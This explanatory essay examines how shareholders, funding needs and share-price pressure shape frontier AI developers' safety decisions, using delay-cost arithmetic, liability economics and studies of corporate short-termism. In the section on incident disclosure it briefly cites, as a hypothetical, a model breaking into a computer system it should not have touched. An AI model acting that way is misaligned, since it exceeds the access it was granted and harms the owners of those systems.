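# How investors and markets constrain the safety decisions of AI developers

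## How AI developers are financed and what a safety decision costs them

A frontier developer, also called an AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Sometimes one of these companies makes a safety-motivated decision, giving up speed, revenue or reach to lower the risk of harm. For example, it may delay training its next model, withhold a finished one, or turn away a customer.

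A safety decision can cost an AI developer money, and part of the loss falls on the people who own or fund the company. The pressure that their expected reactions put on the company's choices is called market discipline. In most industries people see some good in this pressure, because it should keep managers from wasting money. With AI, the worry is that it will discourage safety decisions that reduce profit. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) described a company under pressure from shareholders to profit from a technology that its own leaders call an existential threat. The strength of that pressure depends on who owns the developer, how soon it needs more money, and how much the decision costs.

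### Shares, valuations and listings

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out and, usually, a vote on who sits on the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. A share's value depends on what people expect the company to earn later, so a company that has barely made a profit can be worth a great deal, and its value can change sharply on news that doesn't affect this year's revenue. Investors discount money they expect to receive further in the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents now.

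A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Investors have usually bought only a small part of the company at that price. A private company, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. OpenAI raised $11 billion this way in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The new investors therefore bought less than 1 percent of the company, and the price they paid was used to value the rest. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells shares to someone else, and the company receives nothing.

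An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus, the S-1, which describes its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Its October filing had 93 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Huamani notes.

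Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The company had sold them at $83, and the first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). By the close, its value was $1.75 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that implies a little under a billion shares sold, out of roughly 18 billion. The free float (the shares that can actually be traded) was therefore small at the start, perhaps a twentieth of the total. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for retail investors (private individuals), according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

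Anthropic received no cash from the first morning's jump in its share price; the gain went to those who had bought at $83. A share price affects a listed company indirectly, when the company next sells shares, uses them to buy another firm or pays its staff in them.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of it. There is little precedent, since few PBCs have gone public and those that have are far smaller than Anthropic.

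### Who owns the frontier developers

Google DeepMind has no shares of its own because it is a unit of Alphabet, Google's Nasdaq-listed parent company. Meta's AI laboratory is likewise part of Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram. An Alphabet shareholder who dislikes a delay to a Gemini model can only sell Alphabet shares, which also include a stake in its search advertising and cloud computing businesses. A safety decision could therefore cost the AI unit a lot of money and still barely affect the share price. The founders of both companies also hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can hardly outvote them.

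SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the developer of the Grok models and went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion according to CBS News, or $85 billion according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, SpaceX took in $7.6 billion in AI revenue in the third quarter, more than it earned from its Starlink satellite internet service. That revenue includes computing leases, and the reported deals behind its growth include ones with Anthropic and Google, so SpaceX shareholders' returns depend partly on its rivals' demand for computing power.

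Anthropic is the only one of the listed companies whose business is almost entirely frontier models, so news about its models concerns nearly the whole business its shareholders own. Those shareholders have less voting power than usual, however, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect a majority of the board.

OpenAI is still private in December 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. Ma reports that, with "everything happening with safety", he thought it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Altman also defended the company's awkward split between a nonprofit and a for-profit, saying OpenAI must be able to make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders. Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. *The New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, with the SpaceX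 offering a top consideration. SpaceX shares had jumped at first and then fallen quickly.

*Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) suggests Anthropic might argue the opposite, that a listing improves safety because a public company has to be more transparent. The two positions are compatible, because outsiders may learn more about a listed company's risks and also press it harder for profits.

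### Why the frontier needs outside capital

OpenAI is still private, but it depends on investors because it keeps needing their money. They committed $122 billion in a round completed in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). By September the company was looking for another $30 billion. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, it later cut that target to $20 billion, and at the start of December it was struggling to raise more than the first $11 billion. The same article says OpenAI will go public in the first half of 2027.

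Computing power takes much of this money. A developer needs very large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and more to run it for customers, and it has to reserve that capacity well before it knows what the model will earn. Cirrone and Chu (2026) report in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the $81.3 billion from the largest IPO in history covers about one year of Anthropic's computing costs, after which the company still has very large contracts that it cannot cancel. Before the listing, a contract for computing power with xAI, the AI developer inside SpaceX, reportedly cost Anthropic $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances that the investor site Augment made before the prospectus was public. Three months of that contract would have used up more than three quarters of Anthropic's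 reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. But revenue was growing fast enough that the company reportedly projected its first operating profit for the following quarter.

Primack concludes that "no frontier lab can just sit on the capital markets sidelines." This is truer of Anthropic and OpenAI than of Alphabet or Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits. A company that must raise money from investors again within a year has more reason to care what they think of a delay than one that can wait.

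### What each kind of safety decision costs

Delaying the training of a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, costs little at first because customers keep paying for existing models, in which Primack saw plenty of untapped revenue. The loss comes months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. As a rough estimate, if everything a company worth $1.75 trillion will ever earn and spend were delayed by three months, its value would fall by about 2.4 percent, or $41 billion, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. Although that is an enormous sum, a technology company's share price can move by the same percentage in a day without any news.

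The true cost may be much higher. The calculation assumes that customers wait, but some will switch permanently to a rival with a better model. It also assumes that spending is delayed along with revenue, but payments under contracts the company cannot cancel remain due on schedule. The developer can reduce the cost by using the idle chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If it has not yet committed the money, a slower pace may even save some, and Primack mentions the cynical view that "pacing" would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing.

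Withholding a finished model has a higher immediate cost. The developer loses sales from the planned release date onwards, and because it has already paid for training, it has much less spending left to avoid. Delay also reduces what it can recover, since a model that leads the field in spring may be ordinary by autumn. Restricting the model, for instance to vetted customers or to uses with extra safeguards, keeps part of the revenue. Using it only inside the company does too, but this addresses the danger only if it comes from outside misuse rather than the model's own behaviour.

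When a developer refuses a customer or a use, it first loses the value of the contract, starting when the contract would have begun or when the customer cancels. That loss is easy to count, but the customer's next step is harder to foresee. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept restrictions, and the company ended up on what SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* calls a military blacklist. By refusing one kind of use, a developer can also lose business it had no objection to.

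Moving staff and computing power to safety work is the least visible of these decisions, because no product is withdrawn and no customer leaves. The company pays the same salaries but its models improve more slowly, which outsiders may notice a year later or never. In an interview on the day of the listing, which Huamani quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but chooses perhaps 90, using the surplus to build the model "in the right way". Investors cannot measure that surplus, so the company can easily make the decision, and just as easily reverse it, without a market reaction.

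Disclosing an incident, such as a model breaking into a computer system it should not have touched, gives up no capacity, but other people's responses can make it costly. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists what incidents can mean for investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damage to the trust of business customers. Customers can lose trust within days, while lawsuits and new rules take years. Disclosure does not cause all of these costs, because the incident itself creates the liability and the security problem, and an incident that leaks out later may do more damage than one the company reported. A listed developer is also less free to stay silent, since US securities law forbids it to mislead investors by leaving out important facts.

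If investors dislike any of these decisions, shareholders in a listed company can sell, which pushes the price down, or they can vote against directors or sue them. Those who fund a private company can invest less, or insist on a lower valuation and stricter terms, and buyers in secondary sales can offer less for existing shares. Some large investors also supply the developer with chips or cloud computing, and can use those contracts to bargain. Employees own shares too, and a fall in the share price gives them a reason to leave. Investors may also do nothing, because they expect an accident to cost them more than the caution does.

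## How an expected market reaction can change a safety decision

When a listed AI developer announces a delay, investors revise their estimates of what it will earn and when, and the share price can move within minutes. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) argues that trading in existing shares affects a business only if the share price leads someone in or around the business to act differently. Managers who expect the price to react may change the decision before they announce it.

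### From the share price back to managers

When a developer's share price falls, it has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money. Suppose Anthropic wanted another $80 billion, about as much as it raised in its listing. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it would have to issue new shares equal to 4.6 percent of the existing ones. After a 10 percent fall in the price, it would have to issue 5.1 percent. Existing shareholders would therefore give up a little under half a percent more of the company, which they could bear. A developer is in much more trouble if it has computing bills to pay and investors refuse to buy at anything near the old price.

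According to Bond and colleagues, shareholders tie executives' pay to the share price because they believe the price contains information about the company's value. An executive who owns $100 million in shares loses $1 million when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price will recover within two years, that loss matters to an executive who must sell next month but not to one who will hold the shares for ten years.

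Unhappy shareholders can also vote against directors, and a low share price makes the company cheaper for a buyer who would replace the management. The effect of a low price on takeovers is hard to measure because prices also rise when investors expect a bid. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in a separate paper also titled *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, got around this by using price changes caused by withdrawals from mutual funds. They found that a fall in valuation from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the likelihood of an acquisition by seven percentage points, compared with an average likelihood of 6 percent. That is a large effect for an ordinary company, but few buyers could afford a developer worth more than a trillion dollars. A hostile buyer of Anthropic's shares would also still face a board whose majority the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect.

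A fall in the share price also gives shareholders a loss to sue over. In a securities case, they generally have to show that the company misled them, which is difficult if it announced the delay openly and gave its reasons. The company may also have to grant its staff more shares to keep them after a fall.

Managers can also learn from their company's share price. In an example from Bond and colleagues, a company bids for another firm, its own share price drops, and the manager concludes that investors have noticed a flaw in the deal and cancels it. The manager may know the company better than any single investor and still learn from the price, as long as investors together know something the manager has missed, such as what competitors are planning.

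When a company delays a model for safety reasons, investors may have a good idea of how many customers will switch to a rival, but they know much less than the company's own researchers about whether the model is dangerous. A fall in the share price is therefore better evidence of the delay's cost than of its safety benefit, and a manager who treats it as a judgement on the whole decision will abandon the delay too easily. Prices also move for unrelated reasons, such as a fund having to sell quickly, and managers may mistake these movements for information about the decision.

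### What a delay costs shareholders

In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what a six-week delay could cost.

At a discount rate r, a dollar that arrives after s years is worth exp(−rs) today. (The rate compounds continuously here, which makes the algebra easier and changes the result only slightly.) If the same dollar arrives t years later than planned, its value today shrinks by a further factor of exp(−rt). This factor does not depend on s. If every payment into and out of the company slips by t, then the value of the whole company shrinks by the same factor, however fast its revenue is growing, and shareholders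 lose a fraction

1 − exp(−rt)

of what they own. Six weeks is 0.115 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent the loss is about 1.15 percent, or some $20 billion for a company worth $1.75 trillion. Investors who consider AI companies risky may use a higher rate, and at 20 percent the loss would be about $40 billion.

Bills that must still be paid on schedule add to the $20 billion, but they are small by comparison. For instance, six weeks of Anthropic's reported contract with xAI would cost about $1.7 billion.

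Losing customers can cost the company more than the delay itself. Suppose some customers leave during the six-week wait and never return, making all later cash flows 5 percent smaller. The company is then worth 0.95 × exp(−rt) times its former value, a loss of 6.1 percent or about $107 billion. Most of this loss comes from the lost customers. A permanent loss of 1.2 percent of the business would cost as much as the six-week delay.

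How many customers leave depends largely on what rivals do during the pause. If all the leading developers paused together, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the cost would fall back towards 1.15 percent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreement to pause at certain safety thresholds as one way developers could cooperate. But antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause may look like such an agreement. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even from lawful cooperation.

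Anthropic's delay was much narrower than the one in the formula. It affected only an unreleased generation of models, and the current ones stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Suppose a third of the company's value comes from sales that only the next model can bring, and later models arrive on their original schedule. Then only that third is delayed, and the cost is about 0.4 percent of the company's value, or $7 billion. If every later model is also six weeks late, more of the value is delayed and the cost rises back towards $20 billion. These figures cover one side of the decision and do not forecast the share price, which rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan.

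### When a delay pays for itself

Shareholders gain from a delay if it makes a disaster less likely, since a disaster would destroy some or all of what they own. Let c be the fraction of the company's value that the delay costs, L the fraction that a disaster would destroy, and p the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of the disaster. The expected saving is p × L. To a close approximation, the delay pays for itself when p × L is at least c, or in other words when

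p ≥ c / L.

The six-week delay costs 1.15 percent, so the break-even is 1.15 percentage points if the disaster would wipe the company out and about 3.8 points if it would destroy 30 percent of the company's value. If the company also permanently loses 5 percent of its business, these figures rise to about 6 and 20 points.

To reach 1.15 points, the delay would have to cut the chance of ruin from, say, 3 percent to 1.85 percent. If the chance started at 1 percent, the delay would cost shareholders more than it saved them even if it removed the danger completely. Each extra week costs about 0.19 percent, so shareholders benefit from another week only if it lowers the chance of ruin by at least 0.19 points. The first weeks probably do the most good, assuming researchers start with the worst problems they know of.

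A finance department can roughly estimate the cost of a safety delay, but the safety team has to rely on judgement to estimate the benefit, because nobody can measure a change of one percentage point in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. This makes the delay hard to defend in a meeting, even when the benefit would outweigh the cost.

### Harm to people outside the company

The break-even counts only what shareholders lose in a disaster, and the law limits that. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that this rule shifts the risk to someone else, usually the company's creditors, rather than removing it. The rule is practical because, without it, every shareholder would have to track the company's debts and how much the other shareholders could pay.

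Limited liability also makes risky projects more attractive to owners. As an extreme case, Jensen and Meckling imagine an entrepreneur who has put $10,000 into a firm and borrowed $100 million. The owner would favour projects with a tiny chance of an enormous gain, since the lenders would bear nearly all of the loss if a project failed. Lenders can anticipate this, so they refuse the loan, charge more for it or write limits into the contract, and the owner bears the cost. But people whom an AI accident might harm have no contract with the developer, so they cannot charge more for the risk, and many would not know they faced it.

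Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only up to the value of its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. In this model, such injurers take up dangerous activities too often and then take too little care. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

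The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which holds injurers liable only if they took less care than they should have. Proper care frees them from all liability, so they have a stronger reason to take it. Insurance does not solve the problem by itself, because these injurers have little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have to bear. The model is about individuals, but Shavell (2005) expects many, but not all, such conclusions to carry over to firms.

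The same arithmetic works for a company worth $1.75 trillion if the disaster is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to other people, that the damages would take everything the company has, and that a six-week delay costing $20 billion would lower the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. The delay would save shareholders an expected $8.75 billion (half a percent of $1.75 trillion), which is less than it costs them. But it would reduce the expected harm to other people by $50 billion (half a percent of $10 trillion). Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the delay is worth making if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 points, but shareholders come out ahead only if it lowers it by more than about 1.14 points. The example probably overstates what the company could pay in damages, since a market value is an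 estimate of future earnings and much of it would vanish before any court could collect it.

Most accidents are much smaller than this, and a large developer could pay for them in full. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents from accidents that harm outsiders. Customers harmed by a faulty product can stop buying it, so the company faces market pressure as well as legal pressure, but outsiders have no purchases to stop. Trout also finds other distortions at frontier developers. A company bears the whole cost of its safety research while rivals share in the results, and an accident would damage the entire industry's reputation, so competitors would bear part of the loss. He recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers have a reason to monitor developers. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so his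 case for insurance deserves some caution, but the distortions do not depend on it.

### What a fall in the price can mean

If Anthropic announced the hypothetical delay above and its value fell, the fall could have three quite different explanations, though critics might say that investors were punishing safety.

Investors may be right about their own interests. The delay costs shareholders $20 billion and saves them $8.75 billion, so the company's value should fall by $11.25 billion, even if no shareholder is impatient. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why, contrary to a common claim, people who hold shares for a few weeks can still care about the distant future. If the share price already reflects what an investment will eventually earn, traders profit from it on the day the news comes out and need not wait for the earnings.

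The price may also fall too far. If investors notice the lost revenue but overlook the lower risk of disaster, the company's value falls by the full $20 billion, which is $8.75 billion too much even by shareholders' own standards. Trading for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects can also make prices more volatile, which may raise the cost of capital.

Finally, the share price may accurately estimate what shareholders will receive and still leave out most of the harm. If the company had to bear the full $10 trillion, the same delay would save it $50 billion and raise its value by $30 billion. Better disclosure might correct an overreaction, because it gives investors information about the risk, but it would not make them count harm that the company will never pay for. That requires laws that put more of the cost on the company, through liability, compulsory insurance or direct rules.

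### Why managers may sacrifice the future even when investors are not fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that share prices can make managers short-sighted if investors cannot see everything that managers do. Economists have often doubted this because, if investors see through tricks that raise profits now and lower them later, the tricks only reduce the share price, and managers who care about the price will avoid them.

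In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts slowly, and a temporary part, which is noise. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two separately, so investors treat high earnings today as partial evidence of high earnings to come. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for instance by serving clients less well or passing up an investment that would have earned more than the discount rate. Each further dollar borrowed costs more than the one before. Investors see total earnings but not the borrowing.

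Managers care about long-run earnings and also, with a weight π, about the current share price. The weight can stand for the part of their shares that they are about to sell, the chance of a takeover, the need to issue new stock or the link between price and pay. Managers keep borrowing until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r],

where b is the amount borrowed, c′(b) the cost of the last dollar and α the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and managers borrow nothing. With r at 10 percent, π at 0.1 and α at 0.5, it is about 1.83. Managers would then give up $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now, and would turn down any hidden investment that returned less than 83 percent. Even a small concern for today's price can do a lot of damage in the model, because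 investors project a change in current earnings far into the future.

Investors expect managers to inflate earnings, so they subtract the amount they expect. But a manager who stops inflating cannot prove it. If investors expect $10 million of inflation and an honest company reports $100 million, they take its true earnings to be $90 million. If they trusted managers, any manager could gain by inflating earnings. The share price is correct on average, but the company is still worth less than it could be. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does the best it can given what it expects of the other, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

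Much safety work is a hidden investment of this kind. If a developer cuts the hours its staff spend looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI system, its costs fall at once, while the consequences come later or not at all. But when a developer publicly announces a delay, investors can see why revenue is late and allow for it. The model suggests that pressure from the share price harms safety work that investors can't see more than it harms publicly announced measures. It also suggests that managers may cut safety work that would have paid off for shareholders, apart from any harm to outsiders.

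How much of this applies to frontier developers depends on α and π. Current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so its managers gain little by inflating them. A money manager told Stein a joke shared by analysts of such companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic reportedly expected its first operating profit in 2026, so its current earnings may be starting to matter more to investors. Investors also watch revenue growth and test scores, and the same logic should apply to any figure that they extrapolate and that managers can raise by sacrificing something investors can't see.

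Alphabet's advertising profits should lower π for Google DeepMind. But under the model, belonging to a large company could also make matters worse, because investors extrapolate the earnings of a mature business more readily than those of a research unit, and a parent company that wants to show good quarterly figures may take the money from research. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

Stein was responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that pressure from investors was mostly healthy and that managers who complained about it wanted to keep spending other people's money as they pleased. Stein accepts that some of the spending that investors stop is wasteful, but doubts that they can stop only the waste when they cannot see everything managers do. His paper shows that managers can be short-sighted even when investors are perfectly rational. Surveys and field studies are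 needed to find out how common this is in real companies.

### Pressure without a visible punishment

If managers drop a decision because they expect it to lower the share price, the price never falls, and nobody outside the company sees that market pressure changed the decision. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) describes a similar argument about politics by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He argues that many reforms would automatically be punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy, so the market holds back change without anyone forbidding it. For example, a government that never doubles the minimum wage overnight doesn't find out what would have happened if it had.

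Bond and colleagues discuss a financial model by Dow and Gorton with the same feature. In one possible outcome, traders do not study a potential investment because they expect the company not to make it, and the company does not make it because it learns nothing encouraging from the price. The price is efficient in the usual sense, since it correctly reflects that the company will not invest, but a good project may have gone unexamined.

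This makes it hard to judge investor pressure from observed market reactions. A developer might consider four delays that would change its share price by +1, 0, −3 and −8 percent, and go ahead only with those it expects to lower the price by less than 1 percent. An event study, which measures how a share price moves around an announcement, would find an average gain of 0.5 percent, whereas all four delays would have averaged a loss of 2.5 percent. A company that tolerated only smaller falls would show a better average, because it would announce only the delays investors like best.

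Stein makes the same point about ordinary investment. If managers accept only projects with extraordinarily high returns, investors will welcome the few that they announce. Share prices do tend to rise when companies announce more capital spending, but this doesn't rule out short-sightedness, as some economists took it to. Likewise, a share price can rise after one safety delay even when there is heavy pressure against other delays.

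Even the reaction to an announced decision may understate investors' real opinion of it. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang's *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* studies traders who know that managers watch the price. A trader who sells on bad news helps managers notice and correct a mistake, which raises the company's value and reduces the trader's profit. Traders may therefore hold back, and bad news reaches the price more slowly than good news.

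The lack of a price fall does not by itself show hidden pressure, though, since prices would also not fall if investors did not mind caution. Better evidence would come from plans that a company dropped and its internal reasons for dropping them, or from comparing developers that need investors' money soon with developers that do not. Public statements are less useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the pressure has not stopped every costly decision, but the statement does not show how many such decisions the company considered and rejected.

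He also calls the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real". That race would continue without shareholders, because a developer owned entirely by a charity would still lose customers to a faster rival and might decide against a delay for that reason alone.

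## Evidence on short-termism and safety from other industries

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve a company's results or share price sooner. Stein's model shows that it can happen, but not how common it is. Economists have investigated that by questioning executives, comparing listed companies with private ones and examining which kinds of research companies pay for. Fewer studies deal directly with safety, and those cover workplaces, nuclear plants and product recalls. The companies in all these studies differ greatly from frontier developers, so the reasons behind each result matter as much as the result.

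### What executives say they would sacrifice

The most direct evidence comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed financial executives at 401 companies, mostly in November 2003, and interviewed 20 others at length. About 80 percent of the executives surveyed said that if their company looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. Some 55 percent said it might delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. Only 8 percent said it might change its accounting assumptions, which would have raised reported earnings without affecting the business.

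The executives may simply have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks two years after the Enron fraud. But one interviewee gave a practical reason for the preference: auditors can question a company's accounting but can hardly challenge an ordinary business decision. An AI developer could likewise delay safety work, for example by putting off hiring for its testing team until the next quarter, and an auditor would not object.

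Another question described a company whose capital costs it 12 percent a year and which can invest in an equally risky project that returns 16 percent. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. The executives' estimates of the chance that their company would go ahead averaged 80 percent when it would still meet the forecast and 59 percent when the project would make it fall ten cents short. The proportion who were certain that their company would go ahead fell from 45 to 18 percent. The forecast clearly mattered, although about two thirds of the executives still thought the project more likely than not to go ahead when it meant missing the forecast.

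Many executives thought losing some value was less harmful than missing a target. Investors assume that a healthy company can always find another cent or two, so even a small miss makes them suspect hidden trouble. In the interviews, executives also said that the pressure depends on how close the company is to its target. A company that is comfortably ahead can take on a long-term project, while one that has to stretch will postpone it.

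Technology companies were more willing than others to make these sacrifices. Ninety percent might cut discretionary spending, compared with 79 percent of other companies, and 72 percent might delay a project, compared with 53 percent. However, the sample included only about 40 technology companies. Companies that were losing money were also more likely than profitable ones to consider delaying a project (71 percent against 51 percent). This seems to conflict with the idea that investors leave a company alone until it makes a profit, although some of these companies may have considered delays because they were short of cash.

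Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached took part, and their answers about a hypothetical quarter may differ from what they would do in a real one. A bigger problem for using the survey as evidence of market pressure is that executives at the 46 private companies gave much the same answers as those at listed ones and, if anything, were slightly more willing to cut spending. Private companies also have lenders, owners and budgets, so their managers may feel similar pressure to meet targets. In that case, some of the pressure the survey measured has little to do with the stock market, and an AI developer would not avoid it by staying private.

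### Investment before and after a listing

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared companies' accounts instead of their executives' opinions, and did find a large difference between listed and private companies. Private US companies rarely publish their accounts, so the researchers used a database compiled from accounting firms' records to pair each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. Their sample had 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies and covered the years up to 2011.

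The private companies increased their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by an average of 6.8 percent of total assets a year, compared with 3.7 percent for the listed ones. Their investment also responded about 4.4 times as strongly to new opportunities, measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, private companies invested an extra amount equal to about 1.2 percent of their assets, compared with about 0.3 percent for listed companies.

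Short-termism might not be the reason private companies invest more than listed ones. Private owners might like running a bigger business, or listed managers might prefer a quiet life. To test these explanations, Asker and colleagues compared industries by how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Managers gain little by propping up earnings where prices hardly react, and in those industries listed and private companies responded equally to investment opportunities. The difference between them grew as prices became more sensitive to earnings. The researchers also studied companies that had listed without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed. These companies invested less after listing than before.

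This study is good evidence of short-termism among small listed companies. Most of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of the stock market, because few private companies are large enough to pair with the rest. Listed companies in the largest tenth responded to investment opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are among the most valuable companies in the world, so the study gives little reason to expect that being listed will make them underinvest. The study also leaves out research spending, which the database did not record separately.

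The private companies in the comparison were also unlike a private AI developer. Asker and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 94 percent of the larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders, and most were managed by a controlling shareholder. OpenAI is private but relies on outside investors, so the pressure its managers face from investors is probably closer to that at a listed company than at a family firm.

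Other comparisons have found different results. Asker and colleagues cite a study by Gilje and Taillard in which listed natural gas producers responded more than private ones to changes in the gas price. They also cite Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan, who found no gain in productivity at manufacturers that left the stock market. If short-termism had been holding those manufacturers back, one would expect their productivity to have risen after they left.

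A company usually chooses when to list, and may do so just after a breakthrough that it is unlikely to repeat. Its research would then look worse after the listing even if investors had no effect on it. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) avoids this problem by comparing companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The sample in the paper's 2011 draft has 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew between 1985 and 2003, all with patents.

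Companies that withdraw a planned listing may still be weaker than those that go ahead, so Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq share index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, which makes who lists partly a matter of chance. As a check, he found that index movements after each company had made its decision did not predict its later research.

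Listing reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. Important inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Within five years, patents from the acquired firms made up almost a third of the companies' total. *Going Public* (2015) similarly describes newly listed companies bringing out more new products but fewer breakthroughs.

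Pressure from investors is only one possible cause of the decline. Inventors with valuable shares may lose some of their drive, or a company with new capital may sensibly turn from inventing things to selling them. The 2011 draft offers some support for the pressure explanation, because the decline was smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. But these chief executives may differ in other ways too.

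It isn't clear how a similar change would affect safety at an AI developer. A company that became more conventional after listing might do less safety research that takes years and has no product attached, because such work is hard to explain to shareholders. It might also make fewer attempts to build radically new and more dangerous systems.

### Research that takes too long to pay off

Cancer research can show what companies neglect when results take a long time. To get a cancer drug approved, a company normally has to show that patients who take it live longer. This can take many years for early-stage cancer, but it is quicker for advanced cancer because most of those patients have little time left. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for the trial on advanced cancer,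 which took three years, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the trial on early-stage cancer, which took 18 years.

The same pattern appears in their data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Even a patient investor would somewhat prefer the quicker trials, because at a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar is worth 75 cents if it arrives in three years and 18 cents if it arrives in 18. Researchers might also have fewer promising ideas for early-stage cancer.

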